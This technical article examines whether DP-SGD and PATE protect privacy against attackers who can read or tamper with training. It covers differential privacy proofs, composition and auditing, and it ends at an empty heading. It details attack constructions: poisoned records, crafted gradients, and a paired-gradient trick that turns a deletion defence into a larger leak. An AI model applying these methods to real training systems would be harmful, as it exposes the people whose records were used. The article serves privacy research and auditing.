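# Robustness of noisy SGD and PATE to attackers with access during training

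## The two methods and the claim that they resist attackers during training

Noisy stochastic gradient descent (noisy SGD) and PATE, short for private aggregation of teacher ensembles, are two ways to train a machine learning model on sensitive records while revealing little about any one of them. Models can memorise their training data, so if a hospital publishes a diagnostic model, an attacker may be able to find out whether a given patient's record was used in training, or even recover parts of it. Noisy SGD adds random noise to every step of training. PATE trains many models in private, has them vote on the labels of public examples, adds noise to the vote, and trains the model for release on the winning labels. Researchers at Google published both methods in 2016, noisy SGD as a refinement of earlier algorithms. Noisy SGD is now the usual choice, mostly under the name DP-SGD. *Rethinking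 the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists Google and Meta among the companies that use it, and Meta maintains Opacus, an open-source implementation.

*On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017), written by eight of the people behind the two methods, reviews both against design principles for secure computers that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in the 1970s. It considers two kinds of attacker. A "black-box" attacker can feed inputs to the finished model and see its outputs, while a "white-box" attacker can inspect the model's parameters. The paper concentrates on white-box attackers because anyone who holds the parameters can run the model anyway, and because the definition then needs no conditions on how many queries the attacker can make. Both are final-model attackers, who gain access only after training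 is over.

One short paragraph of the note covers attackers with access to the system during training, who might tamper with some of the training data or read intermediate states. The note does not consider these capabilities "in detail for simplicity", but says that noisy SGD and PATE "are rather resilient to those attacker capabilities". It gives no theorem, experiment or citation to support this claim.

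The claim is an aside, hedged with "rather", and shouldn't be held to the standard of a theorem. Still, the people who made it knew these methods well, and such attackers are realistic. Anyone who crowdsources training data lets strangers write part of it. In federated learning, where many devices jointly train one model over a network, someone may intercept the updates they send. Whether the claim is true depends on what the privacy proofs of the two methods cover.

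### Differential privacy

Both proofs establish differential privacy, a property of a randomised algorithm. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that are adjacent, meaning that one contains a single record that the other lacks. An algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

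Suppose a patient, Jane Smith, is deciding whether to let the hospital use her record. Taking part can raise the probability of any output she fears to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times what it would otherwise be, plus $\delta$, so smaller values mean stronger privacy. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7 at $\varepsilon=1$ and about 3,000 at $\varepsilon=8$. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that private training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, reached about 60% accuracy at $\varepsilon\approx1$ and needed $\varepsilon\approx8$ to pass 80%. The $\delta$ term allows for rare failures. An algorithm could use that allowance to expose a $\delta$ fraction of the records outright, so the usual advice is to keep $\delta$ well below one divided by the number of records.

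The inequality holds whatever the attacker already knows. With $\delta=0$, it limits how far any output can shift the odds between two adjacent datasets. For example, if an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Jane's record is in the data, seeing the output of an algorithm with $\varepsilon=1$ can raise that to at most 73%.

Designers build large private algorithms out of small ones using two rules. The post-processing rule says that anything computed from a private output, without using the data again, is at least as private as that output. The adaptive composition rule says that if someone runs a private algorithm, uses its result to choose a second private algorithm, and runs that on the same data, the two results together are still private and their privacy losses add up. The proof splits the joint probability of both results into the probability of the first times the probability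 of the second given the first. The second factor obeys its bound for every possible first result, so the guarantee holds however cleverly someone used the first result to choose the second algorithm. The rule covers the publication of both results, which is important for noisy SGD.

Adding up values of $\varepsilon$ over thousands of steps gives a needlessly pessimistic total. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proposed to measure the cost of each step with the Rényi divergence of some order $\alpha>1$,

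$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the output distributions on two adjacent datasets. If the divergence never exceeds $\rho$, the algorithm costs $\rho$ at order $\alpha$. Costs at the same order add, and a total of $\rho$ converts at the end into $\varepsilon=\rho+\log(1/\delta)/(\alpha-1)$. For Gaussian noise the bookkeeping is very easy. Releasing a number that one record can shift by at most 1, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, costs $\alpha/(2\sigma^2)$. A hundred such releases with $\sigma=10$ cost $\alpha/2$, exactly as much as a single release with $\sigma=1$. At $\delta=10^{-5}$ the conversion is tightest near $\alpha=5.8$ and gives $\varepsilon\approx5.3$. These foundations are solid: *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) carries the definition,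 both rules and the Gaussian cost over into a proof assistant, software that checks a proof mechanically.

### One step of noisy SGD

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. A loss measures how badly the network does on a record, and the gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent repeatedly picks a few records at random, averages their gradients, and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction.

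The obvious way to make this private would be to train normally and add noise to the final parameters. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, rejected it because nobody has a useful bound on how much the final parameters depend on one record, and noise large enough for the worst case would destroy the model. They intervened at the point where the data enter the computation. At step $t$, training draws a batch $B_t$ by including each record independently with probability $q$. It computes the gradient $g_t(x_i)$ for each record in the batch and clips it to a maximum length $C$:

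$$\bar g_t(x_i)=\frac{g_t(x_i)}{\max\left(1,\;\|g_t(x_i)\|_2/C\right)} .$$

A gradient no longer than $C$ passes unchanged, while a longer one keeps its direction and shrinks to length $C$. Then training sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate, and takes a step:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta_t}{L}\left(\sum_{i\in B_t}\bar g_t(x_i)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right).$$

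Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $L$ is the expected batch size. Ordinary deep learning also uses clipping, but usually after averaging the gradients, which would be useless for privacy because one extreme record could dominate the average before it was clipped. Noisy SGD clips each record's gradient before summing, so including Jane's record changes the sum by at most $C$, and noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ masks that change.

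If every record took part in every step, each step would add $\alpha/(2\sigma^2)$ to the privacy loss. Random sampling reduces that amount roughly in proportion to $q^2$ when $q$ is small, but only if the attacker does not know who was in the batch. With $q=0.01$, $\sigma=4$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, ten thousand steps give $\varepsilon\approx1.26$ under the moments accountant, a forerunner of Rényi accounting devised by Abadi and colleagues. The best earlier composition theorem gave 9.34 for the same training run. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their private models reached 90%, 95% and 97% accuracy at $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, 2 and 8, against 98.3% without privacy.

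Dividing by $L$ does not weaken the privacy guarantee when $L$ is a constant fixed in advance, since rescaling a private result is post-processing. But real implementations often divide by a number that depends on the data, such as the actual batch size. Wang and colleagues showed that the usual proof then no longer applies, because one extra record changes the scale of the noise as well as the sum. Every coordinate of the update has its own sample of the noise, so the change of scale becomes easier to detect as the model grows. They also ran audits, which attack a private algorithm to find a lower bound on how much it leaks. Single steps of four published implementations leaked more than the usual bound allows, though the tests used small datasets. The formula is therefore sound for the noisy sum, but a user has to check what the code does with that sum afterwards.

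### One PATE query

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, left the training procedure alone and put the noise somewhere else. They split the private data into $n$ disjoint parts and trained one model, a teacher, on each part, by any method and with no privacy protection at all. To label a public example $x$, each teacher predicts a label, and a counter records the number $n_j(x)$ of teachers that chose label $j$. These counts form the vote histogram. Noise goes onto each count, and only the label with the highest noisy count leaves the system. In the version of Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, the noise is Gaussian:

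$$f(x)=\arg\max_j\left\{n_j(x)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\right\}.$$

The original used Laplace noise, which produces large errors more often. A further refinement from 2018 withholds the label unless the leading count, again with noise added, passes a threshold. Once the teachers have labelled enough public examples, a new model, the student, trains on them, and the owner releases this model. The student never trains on the private data, so its training is post-processing of the labels, and neither releasing its parameters nor answering any number of queries can add to the privacy loss.

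Jane's record sits in one part of the data, so it can influence only one teacher. The proof allows for the worst case, in which the record changes that teacher's behaviour arbitrarily. The teacher still has only one vote, and moving it lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. Suppose 250 teachers split 210 to 40 between two possible labels, and the noise has $\sigma=40$, a level that Papernot and colleagues used in 2018 for ensembles of that size. The label with fewer votes then wins about 0.13% of the time. If Jane's record flips one vote, the split becomes 209 to 41 and that probability rises to about 0.15%, so an observer who sees the label learns almost nothing about her.

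The histogram has moved a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt2$, so the Gaussian formula gives a privacy loss of $\alpha/\sigma^2$ per label in the worst case. When the teachers agree strongly, as in the example, a finer analysis that uses the actual votes gives a much lower privacy loss. In the original MNIST experiment, 250 teachers provided 100 labels, and the student reached 98.0% accuracy. The simple calculation gives $\varepsilon\approx5.80$ for this experiment, and the finer one gives 2.04.

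### Four claims in one sentence

The remark of 2017 runs together things that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, had separated a year earlier. An attacker may have read access to training or write access. With write access the attacker can insert or alter training records, which makes them poisoned records, or can interfere with the learning algorithm itself. The survey's name for the latter is "logic corruption", and its authors considered it very difficult to defend against. The harms differ too. A loss of privacy means that the attacker learns about the training data. A loss of integrity means that the attacker gets the model to behave in a way of the attacker's choosing, for example through a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when an input carries a certain trigger. "Rather resilient" could refer to any combination:

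| Access | Privacy | Integrity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | Seeing intermediate states exposes no record beyond the proven bound | Seeing intermediate states does not help anyone steer or fool the model |
| Tampering | Interfering with training does not expose other people's records beyond the bound | Interfering with training does not give the attacker control over the model |

Differential privacy supports these claims to very different degrees.

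The privacy guarantee holds against an attacker who reads an intermediate state during training if that state is among the outputs that the proof covers.

Privacy under tampering is the combination for which the inventors had a ready argument. In 2016 Abadi and colleagues explicitly allowed for an attacker who controls "some or even all" of the training data apart from the protected record. The definition justifies this, because the inequality holds for every adjacent pair, including pairs in which the attacker wrote every record except Jane's. But $\varepsilon$ is only an upper bound on leakage, so poisoned records may well raise the leakage about Jane from a low level to near that bound without violating any theorem. The argument also covers only poisoned data. An attacker who switches off the noise has replaced $M$ with another algorithm, for which nobody has proved a privacy guarantee.

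The definition also offers limited protection against tampering. Let $S$ be the set of models that misread a stop sign with a sticker on it. One poisoned record can raise the probability that training produces a model in $S$ by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, plus $\delta$. At $\varepsilon=1$ that is a real constraint. At $\varepsilon=8$ it would allow a single record to raise that probability from 3 in 10,000 to nearly 90%, and the bound weakens further with every additional poisoned record (an effect called group privacy). The *SoK* survey by Papernot and colleagues cites a theorem of Kearns and others that no learning algorithm, private or not, can guarantee 90% accuracy against an adversary who may alter a tenth of the training data.

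Differential privacy does not address the threat that read access poses to a model's integrity. Watching a training run changes nothing by itself, but an attacker can use it to learn which records to insert next or which inputs will fool the finished model. Differential privacy limits what an observer learns about the training records but not about the model, and a published intermediate model reveals every parameter.

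The survey also left the privacy half of the question open, because it treated the privacy of data during training as a traditional access control problem outside its scope. That is reasonable for an ordinary training system, where anyone who gets in can copy the data, but less satisfying for noisy SGD and PATE, because each has a proof that already covers some of what an intruder might see.

### What each privacy proof treats as public

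The standard analysis of noisy SGD bounds the privacy loss of each noisy step and adds up the bounds by composition, which covers the joint release of all the results. As Modi and colleagues point out, the guarantee therefore holds even against an attacker who sees all the intermediate models, the successive parameter values $\theta_1,\theta_2,\ldots$ that training produces before the final one. In the usual threat model, which *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) lays out, the attacker may also know the architecture, the loss, the starting parameters and the whole dataset except for whether one record is in it. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), the analysis assumes the release of all intermediate models because researchers do not know how to prove the guarantee otherwise.

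"Intermediate states" include more than intermediate models. A computer running noisy SGD also holds the individual gradients before clipping, the list of records in the current batch, and the noise itself, none of which is public in the proof. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) describes the adversary in the analysis as having "complete access to the model training pipeline". Taken literally, that is too much access, because the adversary could subtract the noise from an update and recover the exact sum of clipped gradients. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) more carefully describes a "practical" adversary who sees the noisy averaged update in each round but no individual gradients or intermediate computations. That description fits an eavesdropper on the network but not an intruder with access to the machine's memory.

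For PATE, the proof covers only the released labels and whatever anyone computes from them. Each label uses up some of the privacy budget, as each gradient does in noisy SGD, a comparison made in *Private Multi-Winner Voting for Machine Learning* (2022). An attacker may watch the student's entire training, because it uses only public examples and labels already counted against the budget. The guarantee does not cover the histogram of votes before noise is added, which *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (2022) argues is sensitive. Whether the guarantee covers the noisy counts depends on the analysis. With Gaussian noise, the worst-case privacy loss of $\alpha/\sigma^2$ would cover their release too, since the winning label is a function of them. The finer analysis behind PATE's low values of $\varepsilon$ would not, because it relies on the output being a single label that hardly ever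 changes. That analysis also makes $\varepsilon$ depend on the private data, so Papernot and colleagues warned in their 2016 paper against publishing $\varepsilon$ without adding noise to it.

PATE's teachers have the least protection because they are trained on raw records without noise or clipping. The same paper acknowledges that the guarantee fails once an adversary has access to their parameters. An intruder who copies a teacher can search it for whatever it memorised, whereas the privacy proof for noisy SGD already assumes that intermediate models are published.

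## Noisy SGD against an attacker who reads and alters every update

The privacy proof for noisy SGD covers much tampering as well as reading. Suppose an attacker sees every intermediate model and, before each new step, may replace every training record except Jane Smith's. Jane's record keeps the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ guarantee, provided that the trainer still clips, samples and adds noise correctly. A contributor to a crowdsourced dataset has far less access than this attacker.

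### Why the guarantee survives tampering

Consider one step. The attacker has chosen the other records, and may have overwritten the model's parameters too. Let $s$ be the sum of the other records' gradients and $g$ Jane's clipped gradient, whose length is at most $C$. Without Jane's record, the noisy sum comes from a Gaussian centred on $s$. With her record, the Gaussian has the same spread but its centre is $s+g$. The Rényi divergence between two such Gaussians depends only on the distance between their centres:

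$$D_\alpha=\frac{\alpha\,\|g\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2C^2}\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Everything the attacker put into $s$ has cancelled out. The attacker can pick parameters at which Jane's record produces a very long gradient, but clipping cuts it back to length $C$. The privacy argument holds even if the trainer doesn't clip the attacker's own gradients, because an enormous one would shift both Gaussians by the same amount, though it would ruin the model. Random sampling then lowers the privacy loss of the step just as it does without an attacker.

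The steps also have to compose while the data keep changing. Modi and colleagues prove that they do. Let $\omega_1$ be the output of the first step, with density $P_1$ if Jane's record is present and $P_1'$ if it is absent. Let $P_2$ and $P_2'$ be the corresponding densities of the second output, computed on whatever data the attacker put in place after seeing $\omega_1$. If the steps cost $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ at order $\alpha$, the divergence $D_\alpha$ for both outputs together satisfies

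$$e^{(\alpha-1)D_\alpha}=\int\left(\frac{P_1(\omega_1)}{P_1'(\omega_1)}\right)^{\alpha}P_1'(\omega_1)\left[\int\left(\frac{P_2(\omega_2|\omega_1)}{P_2'(\omega_2|\omega_1)}\right)^{\alpha}P_2'(\omega_2|\omega_1)\,d\omega_2\right]d\omega_1\;\le\;e^{(\alpha-1)(\rho_1+\rho_2)}.$$

The bracket is at most $e^{(\alpha-1)\rho_2}$ for every possible $\omega_1$, because whatever data the attacker chose in response, the two versions still differ only in Jane's record. We can therefore pull that factor out of the outer integral, which leaves the same expression for the first step alone. Repeating the argument with $\omega_1$ standing for everything released so far covers a whole training run.

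Modi and colleagues wrote the lemma for a defender who deletes suspicious records between steps, but it works for anyone who changes the data, provided that adjacent datasets stay adjacent after the change. An attacker who reacts to released models and leaves Jane's record alone meets that requirement. A cleaning routine may not meet it if it computes the average gradient of the whole dataset and discards the records furthest from it. Adding Jane's record shifts the average and may change which other records survive, leaving two datasets that differ in several records.

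Older formulations of composition allow an even stronger attacker. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) describes an experiment in which an adversary chooses two databases and a private mechanism in each round, based on all earlier outputs. A hidden bit determines which of the two databases each mechanism runs on, and the adversary tries to guess that bit. *On the Choice of Databases in Differential Privacy Composition* (2022) explains that the adversary may pick a new pair of adjacent databases in every round, so even the record under attack can change between rounds.

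The attacker must not set the noise level, though. The "advanced" composition theorem gives a smaller total than adding up the $\varepsilon$ values, but according to *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (2024), it fails if the adversary can choose each mechanism's privacy parameters as the process runs. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) fixes this with a privacy filter, a rule that stops the process before the total passes a preset target. The filter matches the rate of advanced composition, including constants. A trainer should therefore fix $\sigma$ and $q$ in advance or use such a filter.

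The attacker must not see the noise or the sampling either. The earlier example had ten thousand steps, $q=0.01$ and $\varepsilon\approx1.26$. If the attacker knows at which steps training would draw Jane's record if she were in the data, each of those steps, about a hundred in all, adds the full $\alpha/(2\sigma^2)$ to the Rényi bound, and Rényi accounting gives a total of $\varepsilon\approx15$.

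### Turning an attack into a number

The proof doesn't show whether tampering raises the leakage towards the proven limit, or which of the attacker's powers matter. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), by a team from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, investigated both questions by building the attacker.

In the audit, an attacking algorithm called the crafter produces two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, where $D'$ contains one additional record. An honest trainer picks one of the two at random and runs noisy SGD on it. A second attacking algorithm, the distinguisher, receives whatever the attacker may see and guesses which dataset the trainer used. Repeating this many times gives two error rates. The false-positive rate FP is the share of runs on $D$ in which the distinguisher guesses $D'$, and the false-negative rate FN is the share of runs on $D'$ in which it guesses $D$.

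Differential privacy limits how small both can be. Apply the definition to the event that the distinguisher guesses $D'$. This happens with probability $1-\mathrm{FN}$ under $D'$ and FP under $D$, so $1-\mathrm{FN}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FP}+\delta$, or

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FN}}{\mathrm{FP}} .$$

Swapping the two datasets gives the same inequality with FP and FN exchanged, and the audit reports the larger value. A finite number of runs gives only estimates of the error rates, so the team used the upper end of each rate's 95% confidence interval.

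Because of this caution, an attack with 1,000 runs of each kind can't show a leak larger than about 5.60, even against a model trained without noise. A distinguisher that makes no mistakes in those runs could still have a true error rate of 0.37%, and $\log(0.9963/0.0037)$ is about 5.60.

### Six attackers

The team's weakest attacker can only query the finished model. The crafter draws the extra record at random from the same source as the others, and the distinguisher guesses that it was in the training set if the model's loss on it is low. On CIFAR-10 at a proven $\varepsilon$ of 4, the distinguisher detected the record in 1.7% of the runs that included it and wrongly reported it in 0.2% of the runs that didn't. The lower limit on $\varepsilon$ was 0.31.

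Much of the thirteenfold gap between the measured leakage and the proven limit is statistical. The two observed rates alone would give $\log(0.017/0.002)\approx2.1$, but they are based on only about 17 hits and two false alarms, so accounting for the confidence intervals removes most of that estimate. On MNIST the same attacker did hardly better than chance, perhaps because handwritten digits are so alike.

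A stronger attacker supplies a malicious record, which it makes by training its own models on similar data and adjusting an input until those models get it badly wrong. A model trained on that input should behave differently from one that wasn't. This attack raised the lower limits on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Purchase, a set of shopping records.

Showing the distinguisher every intermediate model, with the same malicious record in the data, helped surprisingly little. On Purchase at a proven $\varepsilon$ of 2, the limit was 0.25. The team took this as a sign that the final model reveals almost as much as the whole sequence. But their distinguisher used the sequence crudely, computing the loss on the malicious record at each step and keeping only the average or the maximum.

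The next attacker changes the poisoned record at every step, which raised the limit on Purchase from 0.25 to 0.37. Composition permits this because the adjacent datasets at one step need not resemble those at the next. The distinguisher looks at the loss on a query record that never enters training. Before each step, the crafter searches for the input that would change this loss the most if the model were updated on it once.

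The remaining two attackers write a gradient directly instead of supplying a record, as a participant in federated learning could. Clipping and noise act on gradients, so the proof doesn't depend on where a gradient came from. The crafter first watches training to find a set of parameters that barely move, then submits a gradient of length exactly $C$ that pushes half of them up and half down. The distinguisher measures how far those parameters have moved apart and tests whether noise alone would explain it. With ordinary training data, this attack reached an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 against a proven $\varepsilon$ of 1, and the gap grew at larger $\varepsilon$.

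In the last attack, the crafter also controls the rest of the dataset, so that the other records' gradients cannot obscure the signal. It labels random inputs with the untrained network's own predictions, which leaves the network nothing to learn. The noise would soon move the parameters away from that state, so the team set the learning rate to zero. The attack gave a lower bound on epsilon of 3.6, against a proven upper bound of 4.

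With a learning rate of zero, the model never changes, so someone who saw only the intermediate models would see the same untrained network at every step. The whole leak is in the noisy gradients, which this attacker has to read directly. The result still holds because the proof allows any learning rate and any dataset. Better accounting under the same assumptions can't bring $\varepsilon$ much below 3.6 for this procedure, so a smaller value requires a different algorithm or a restriction on the attacker. But the attack doesn't show that a useful model leaks that much to anyone. The comparison with the other attackers is also unfair, since the team ran the malicious-dataset attack a million times and the others only 1,000 times each.

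### Ordinary data leak nearly as much

Two of the same researchers used a better method in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023). The attacker again sees every noisy update and inserts gradients, and lacks only the noise itself and the choice of batches. On CIFAR-10 at a proven $\varepsilon$ of 8, the gradient attack of 2021 had established a leak of less than 1, while the new audit established 5.80, on a model with 79% accuracy and a normal learning rate.

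Most of the improvement came from the statistics. Nasr and colleagues got an observation from every step, whereas the 2021 audit got only one guess from each training run. At each step, they computed the noisy gradient sum twice, once with a test gradient and once without. The test gradient equals $C$ in one coordinate and zero in all others. The score is the noisy sum's value in that coordinate. After rescaling, it follows a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, centred on 0 without the test gradient and on 1 with it.

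An auditor who knows the shape of the two distributions needs far fewer observations. At $\delta=10^{-5}$, $\varepsilon$ depends on very rare outcomes, and a method that makes no assumptions has to wait for them to happen. For two Gaussians of equal width, common outcomes are enough, because

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{FP})-\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FN})$$

gives the distance between the centres in standard deviations, wherever the distinguisher puts its threshold ($\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian). The value of $\mu$ then determines $\varepsilon$ for any $\delta$. In one test, the general method needed 100 million observations to come close to the proven bound, and the Gaussian method needed 1,000.

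Nasr and colleagues computed each limit with both confidence intervals and a Bayesian method. On CIFAR-10, these gave 3.40 and 3.73, respectively, at a proven $\varepsilon$ of 4, and 5.80 and 7.09 at 8. Random-pixel images with random labels gave 7.14 and 7.12 at 8. So the leakage can come close to the proven bound even if the attacker does not use a contrived dataset.

These figures describe whole training runs, but the audit measures single steps. Nasr and colleagues converted the single-step measurements into whole-run figures using the same kind of composition theorem that the privacy proof uses, so the audit does not independently test composition. They also mention that the audit would probably miss a biased sampling routine.

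Modi and colleagues make two further criticisms of audits reported as tight. First, auditors often choose the distinguisher's threshold on the same observations that they use to calculate the limit, which Nasr and colleagues themselves call "technically not valid". In Modi and colleagues' final-model audits, choosing the threshold on separate runs often made the limits three to ten times looser. The choice matters much less for single Gaussian steps, where any threshold gives about the same $\mu$. Second, random sampling makes the scores non-Gaussian. If a record in the dataset takes part with probability one half, the score follows a mixture of two Gaussians, and no single $\mu$ describes the resulting trade-off between errors.

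An attacker who reads every update can succeed without writing gradients. Nasr and colleagues tested an attacker who could only insert records, using images crafted so that their gradients point in directions that ordinary images' gradients do not. The limits stayed close to the proven bound for $\varepsilon$ below 10 against a Wide ResNet, a common type of image network, but showed a large gap against a simpler convolutional network. Nasr and colleagues used only the first 250 of 2,500 steps because later steps leaked less to this attacker.

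Hiding the updates from the attacker made a bigger difference. When the attacker inserted one record and saw only the finished model, the measured lower bound on ε for CIFAR-10 fell to about 1.6, against a proven upper bound of 8. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) later reached 6.95 against a proven 10 by crafting the starting parameters and training on only 1,000 records.

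### Audits within a single training run

The newest audits work while the real model trains. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) monitors the noisy gradients and can expose a faulty implementation before a single run ends. It obtained a lower limit after 250 observations, though only for one step and without the effect of sampling. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) applies sequential testing to a run with many one-coordinate test gradients and a proven $\varepsilon$ of 6.56. According to the paper, such gradients are easy to detect but need not be the worst case, so a lower limit below 6.56 would not show that the proof is loose.

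In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) aimed to measure leakage over the whole training run. They added 5,000 test gradients to the training of a CIFAR-10 model, which lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. To get a score for each test gradient, they summed the noisy updates in its direction over all 2,500 steps and divided by $\sqrt{2500}$. They then fitted one Gaussian to the scores of gradients in the training data and another to the scores of gradients that were not.

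Their settings illustrate what a large $\varepsilon$ means in practice. With $C=1$, $q\approx0.082$ and $\sigma\approx2.62$, the centres of the two Gaussians are 4.1 apart and each has a standard deviation of about 2.6. An attacker who reads every update and puts the threshold halfway between the centres still guesses wrong about 22% of the time. Yet the proven $\varepsilon$ is 8, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of up to about 3,000. Differences that large occur only in the tails, where a rare extreme score makes the attacker nearly certain.

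The audit gave a lower limit of 6.65 out of 8. Two earlier one-run methods, which lose information by turning each score into a yes-or-no guess, gave 4.70 and 3.33. Agrawal and colleagues get the higher figure by assuming that the scores are Gaussian, and they estimate that in their setting the true distribution deviates from a Gaussian by about $2\times10^{-8}$, far less than $\delta$. They also assume that the real training records contribute nothing in the direction of a test gradient. The scores they observed agreed with that except in the extreme tails, where they had few samples. Since $\varepsilon$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$ depends on the tails, 6.65 is better treated as an estimate under a plausible model than as a proven minimum.

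Audits of this kind are most useful for checking whether the trainer really does clip, sample and add noise as the proof requires. Agrawal and colleagues planted three mistakes in code that claimed $\varepsilon=8$:

| What the code does | True ε | Lower limit from the audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the algorithm correctly | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| Sizes the noise for half the actual clipping length | 22.0 | 15.8 |
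| Runs twice as many steps as planned | 12.1 | 9.8 |
| Samples records at twice the stated rate | 18.9 | 16.2 |

The limit exceeded 8 for each mistake, so the audit detected all three. Of the two earlier one-run methods, one detected two of the mistakes and the other detected none. Nasr and colleagues had run similar tests on code with a stated $\varepsilon$ of 1.27. When the code clipped the average gradient instead of each record's gradient, their audit showed an $\varepsilon$ above 35. Their audit also detected noise that was only slightly too weak, with a true $\varepsilon$ of 1.57.

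### A defence that gradient attackers defeat

Modi and colleagues aimed to reduce actual leakage well below the proven bound. Their defence deletes the records with the largest gradients during training, and their composition lemma shows that this leaves the proven $\varepsilon$ unchanged. Against attackers who saw only the final model and had planted a single odd record, the defence often reduced measured leakage to about zero, even at a proven $\varepsilon$ of 10.

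An attacker who writes gradients can use the defence to increase leakage. Modi and colleagues inserted 500 gradients of size 1 and 600 of size 5/6 pointing the opposite way, so the two sets cancelled. Without the defence, the audit found a lower limit on $\varepsilon$ of 4.43 for the whole group. The defence removed the 500 larger gradients, leaving the other 600 unopposed, and the limit rose to 27.26. This does not violate the $\varepsilon=10$ guarantee, which covers one record, not 1,100 at once, but the attack did remove the extra protection that the defence had seemed to offer. Modi and colleagues could not carry out the same attack with real records, because they could not reliably control the size of the records' gradients throughout training.

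## Noisy SGD when only the final model is visible

Most trainers publish only the final model. The composition bound on $\varepsilon$ allows for an attacker who reads every intermediate model, so it may greatly overstate what an attacker who sees only the final model can learn. An intruder who reads the intermediate models gains a lot if hiding them would lower the true $\varepsilon$ from 8 to 1, but nothing if hiding them has no effect. The 2021 audit made only crude use of the intermediate models and did not settle which is the case.

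### How later noise hides an earlier record

Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018) proved in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* that after training has used Jane's record, the noise in later steps can hide it further, provided nobody sees the model until training ends.

Take two runs that start a distance $d$ apart and then go through the same $T$ updates. Each update applies a contractive map, meaning one that never moves two points further apart, and then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. The end points satisfy

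$$D_\alpha(X_T\,\|\,X_T')\;\le\;\frac{\alpha\,d^2}{2Ts^2}.$$

If the maps leave every point where it is, the noise adds up to a variance of $Ts^2$, which gives the usual Gaussian formula. To cover all other contractive maps, Feldman and colleagues used a "shifted" divergence, which compares two distributions after moving one of them by up to a distance $z$ to make them as similar as possible. Each time noise is added, the proof can reduce $z$ by $a$ if it adds $\alpha a^2/(2s^2)$ to the bound on the divergence. A contractive map never increases the shifted divergence. The proof starts with $z=d$, where the divergence is zero, and reduces $z$ by $d/T$ at each step. The total added over $T$ steps is $T\cdot\alpha(d/T)^2/(2s^2)$, which is the bound above.

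They applied this to a single pass through $n$ records, one per step. Suppose no gradient is longer than $C$ and each step adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma C$. Adjacent datasets here differ by swapping one record for another, so the gradient at that step can change by up to $2C$. The record in position $t$ then has a privacy loss of at most

$$\frac{2\alpha}{\sigma^2\,(n+1-t)} .$$

Only one step's noise protects the last record, so its bound on privacy loss is $n$ times larger than the first record's. Unlike amplification by random sampling, this protection holds even if the attacker knows the order of the records.

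Suppose $n=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=2$, Jane's record comes first, and the loss is linear, so that gradients do not depend on the current parameters. An attacker who reads the model right after her step can tell her record from the most different substitute with 69% accuracy. An attacker who sees only the final model, after the other 9,999 steps, can do so with 50.2% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Read access during training is clearly valuable in this case. In ordinary federated learning, participants receive the intermediate models, so an attacker among them is not limited to the final one.

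### Why the loss has to be convex

The argument holds only if every update is contractive. A gradient step is contractive if the loss is convex and $\beta$-smooth and the learning rate $\eta$ is at most $2/\beta$. Convex means that a straight line between two points on the graph of the loss never passes below the graph. $\beta$-smooth means that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance.

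Neural networks have losses with both valleys and hills. In one dimension, a valley with loss $\beta w^2/2$ multiplies the distance between two runs by $|1-\eta\beta|$ at each step, which is at most 1. On a hill with loss $-\beta w^2/2$, the factor is $1+\eta\beta$. With $\eta\beta=0.1$, a hundred steps on the hill multiply the distance by almost 14,000, so later noise has to hide a much larger difference than the one Jane's record made.

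### When more steps stop costing privacy

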